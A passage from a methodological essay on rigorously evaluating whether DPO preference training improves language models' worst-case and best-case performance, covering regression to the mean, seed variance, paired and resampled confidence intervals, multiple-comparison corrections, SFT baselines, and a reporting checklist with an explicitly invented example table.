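Both models therefore need to be compared at the same temperature, and at several temperatures rather than one. DPO often concentrates a model's probabilities, much as a lower temperature does, so the comparison has to show whether the starting model could have reached the same consistency at a lower temperature.

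Temperature zero doesn't remove chance entirely, either. Xu and colleagues ran an untrained model twice at temperature zero on 200 mathematics problems. Between the two runs, nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most of these changes came from the way servers process requests in batches. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

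### Regression to the mean

A model fails some problems in a test through bad luck, and it will tend to do better on those next time. This is regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. In four attempts at each, it will fail every time on about 63 problems (1 in 16) and succeed every time on about 63 others. If the unchanged model then makes four new attempts at each, it will solve about 59 (94%) of the first group at least once, but only about 4 of the second group on every attempt.

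If the second run had come from a DPO model, someone might credit DPO with rescuing nearly all the "impossible" problems and blame it for losing nearly all the "mastered" ones. Problems in the Sequent-Prover results were grouped this way, without a second run of the base model to show how many of its failures were bad luck. Averages over all problems don't have this bias, because the problems aren't selected by their first result.

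Giving a model many more attempts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Xu and colleagues twice gave an untrained Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. In the second run it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first. One repeat of the baseline isn't enough to measure this effect, so they compared every pair of eleven runs. The untrained model "newly solved" an average of 17.6% of the problems it had missed, with a range of 0% to 36%. Three runs of a self-training method newly solved 36%, 17% and 19%, all within that range. Models trained on a stronger model's answers newly solved 55–67%.

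Researchers who group prompts by difficulty should therefore run the starting model twice, using the first run to form the groups and the second as the baseline for the trained model. If they already have 16 answers per prompt, they can use eight for each purpose. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) used a similar check when testing whether advice from a larger model made Claude Haiku fail problems it had previously solved. Haiku also retried those problems without advice, and the failure rates were comparable.

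This pattern is strong in Cacioli's data. Of the questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Of those that Llama 3 answered correctly at least 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Some of this is unavoidable, since accuracy near 0% can hardly fall. Cacioli argues that regression isn't the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 lost ground in physics while a newer Qwen model lost ground in law.

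### Variation between training runs

Training the model again could also give a different result. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 variants of DPO, using five seeds for each. Across those seeds, standard DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 95% interval for its average is about ±2.8 points.

The highest-scoring variant, ORPO, which combines SFT with preference training, averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points above standard DPO. That lead would be significant in a single comparison ($p=0.013$), but Li made 19 comparisons with standard DPO and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. After the correction, only SimPO, a variant without a reference model, differed significantly from standard DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

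Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains, but the data support only the weaker claim that the experiment didn't establish any. Li says that five seeds are enough to detect differences of one point. But with a standard deviation of 2.3, the true difference would have to be about 4.6 points for even an uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Researchers also need to check that different seeds produce different runs. Li found that a bug in the training software kept the data in the same order regardless of the seed, which made many runs identical. After fixing it, Li reran standard DPO with three seeds and got 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, a much narrower spread than in the larger experiment.

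All these scores came from single answers at temperature zero, so they don't show how much the floor or the top varies between seeds. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on individual problems. They trained the same self-training method with three seeds and counted how many problems the model lost for each one it gained. The ratios were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so the first run alone would suggest that the method gains more problems than it loses, and either of the others would suggest the opposite.

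### Error bars for the floor and the top

Sixteen answers to each of 100 prompts aren't 1,600 independent results, because answers to the same prompt share its difficulty. If success rates range evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points for average accuracy, when the correct figure is 3.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes the same problem for questions that share a reading passage. On one benchmark, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

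Comparing two models on the same prompts removes much of this uncertainty, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

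Tail statistics rarely have a simple formula for the standard error, so resampling is easier. The evaluator draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Each prompt keeps all its answers from both models. The evaluator then calculates the change in the expected worst and best of four, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way, and also runs its test on two samples from the same model to check its result when nothing has changed. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and resampled intervals.

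A report that claims only the floor rose should give a confidence interval for the difference between the floor gain and the top gain. Suppose the floor gains 0.6 ± 0.5 points and the top gains 0.4 ± 0.5. The first gain is significant and the second isn't, but if the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is 0.2 ± 0.7. The data are compatible with equal gains at both ends, or even with a larger gain at the top. The evaluator can get this interval directly by resampling and recording the floor gain minus the top gain each time.

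Reporting many statistics also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

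### Was it DPO?

Even a real gain may not come from learning from preferences. The first comparison should be with the exact checkpoint DPO started from, because a comparison with the base model would mix the effects of DPO and SFT.

The next comparison is with further SFT, since any extra training might have helped. In Sequent-Prover, further SFT with the same amount of computation raised pass^4 as much as DPO did. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when reconstructing texts: fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone helped only marginally. Using the chosen answers for SFT tests whether the rejected ones added anything. The comparison should account for computation, because DPO processes two answers per pair and also runs the reference model. In Li's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO took 20 minutes and SFT took 14 for the same number of passes through the data.

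One such comparison may not hold for larger models. With 1.5 billion parameters, Li's SFT model scored 54.4% on GSM8K and the DPO model scored 49.1%. With 7 billion, the SFT model scored 76.4% and the DPO model 83.9%. The SFT examples were the dataset's own solutions, while the DPO pairs came from the model's answers, so the two models differed in training data as well as method.

Finally, the starting model should get more attempts than the DPO-trained model, to check whether DPO only made existing solutions more common. If DPO raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 20% to 50%, the trained model's single attempt succeeds about as often as three attempts by the starting model, which would solve the problem at least once 49% of the time. Sampling and scoring the preference pairs also takes computation that the developer could have used for best-of-n with the starting model.

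### What to report

Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds and a measured baseline, with an interval, for every statistic. For a claim about the floor or the top, a report should state:

- the starting checkpoint, the source of the preference pairs, $\beta$, and the result for each training seed
- the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt, the temperature, and the share of answers that hit the length limit
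- the judge's exact version and instructions, how often it agrees with itself, and how many answers received the highest and lowest marks
- the mean, the floor and the top for the same $k$, with paired intervals and an interval for the floor gain minus the top gain
- the results of a second run of the starting model and of further SFT at equal compute
- how many comparisons the researchers made, and which they had planned in advance

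Publishing every score, labelled by prompt, would let readers calculate anything the report leaves out.

The table shows how the main results might look. **All its numbers are invented.** The example uses 500 writing prompts, with answers graded from 0 to 10, and 400 programming problems. Each prompt or problem has 16 answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The figures for further SFT and DPO are averages over three seeds, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

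| Invented results | Start | Start, second run | Further SFT | DPO | DPO minus start | DPO minus further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: mean | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 | +0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) | +0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |
| Writing: worst of 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | +1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) | +0.8 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Lowest and highest seed | – | – | 4.7, 4.9 | 5.4, 5.8 | – | – |
| Writing: best of 4 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 | +0.3 (0.0 to 0.6) | +0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) |
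| Floor gain minus top gain | – | – | – | – | +0.9 (0.5 to 1.3) | +0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) |
| Answers with top mark | 3% | 3% | 4% | 5% | +2 (0 to 4) | +1 (−1 to 3) |
| Median length in words | 210 | 208 | 220 | 290 | +80 | +70 |
| Programs: pass@1 | 52% | 52% | 55% | 58% | +6 (3 to 9) | +3 (0 to 6) |
| Programs: pass^4 | 30% | 31% | 34% | 36% | +6 (2 to 10) | +2 (−2 to 6) |
| Programs: pass@4 | 72% | 71% | 73% | 76% | +4 (1 to 7) | +3 (0 to 6) |

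In this invented case, the floor for writing rose more than the top. Few answers had the maximum score, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the difference. Further SFT alone produced a third of the floor gain. On the programming problems, DPO's lead over further SFT in pass^4 could be chance. The written answers also grew by 80 words, so the writing result would need to be checked with a judge that doesn't favour length.
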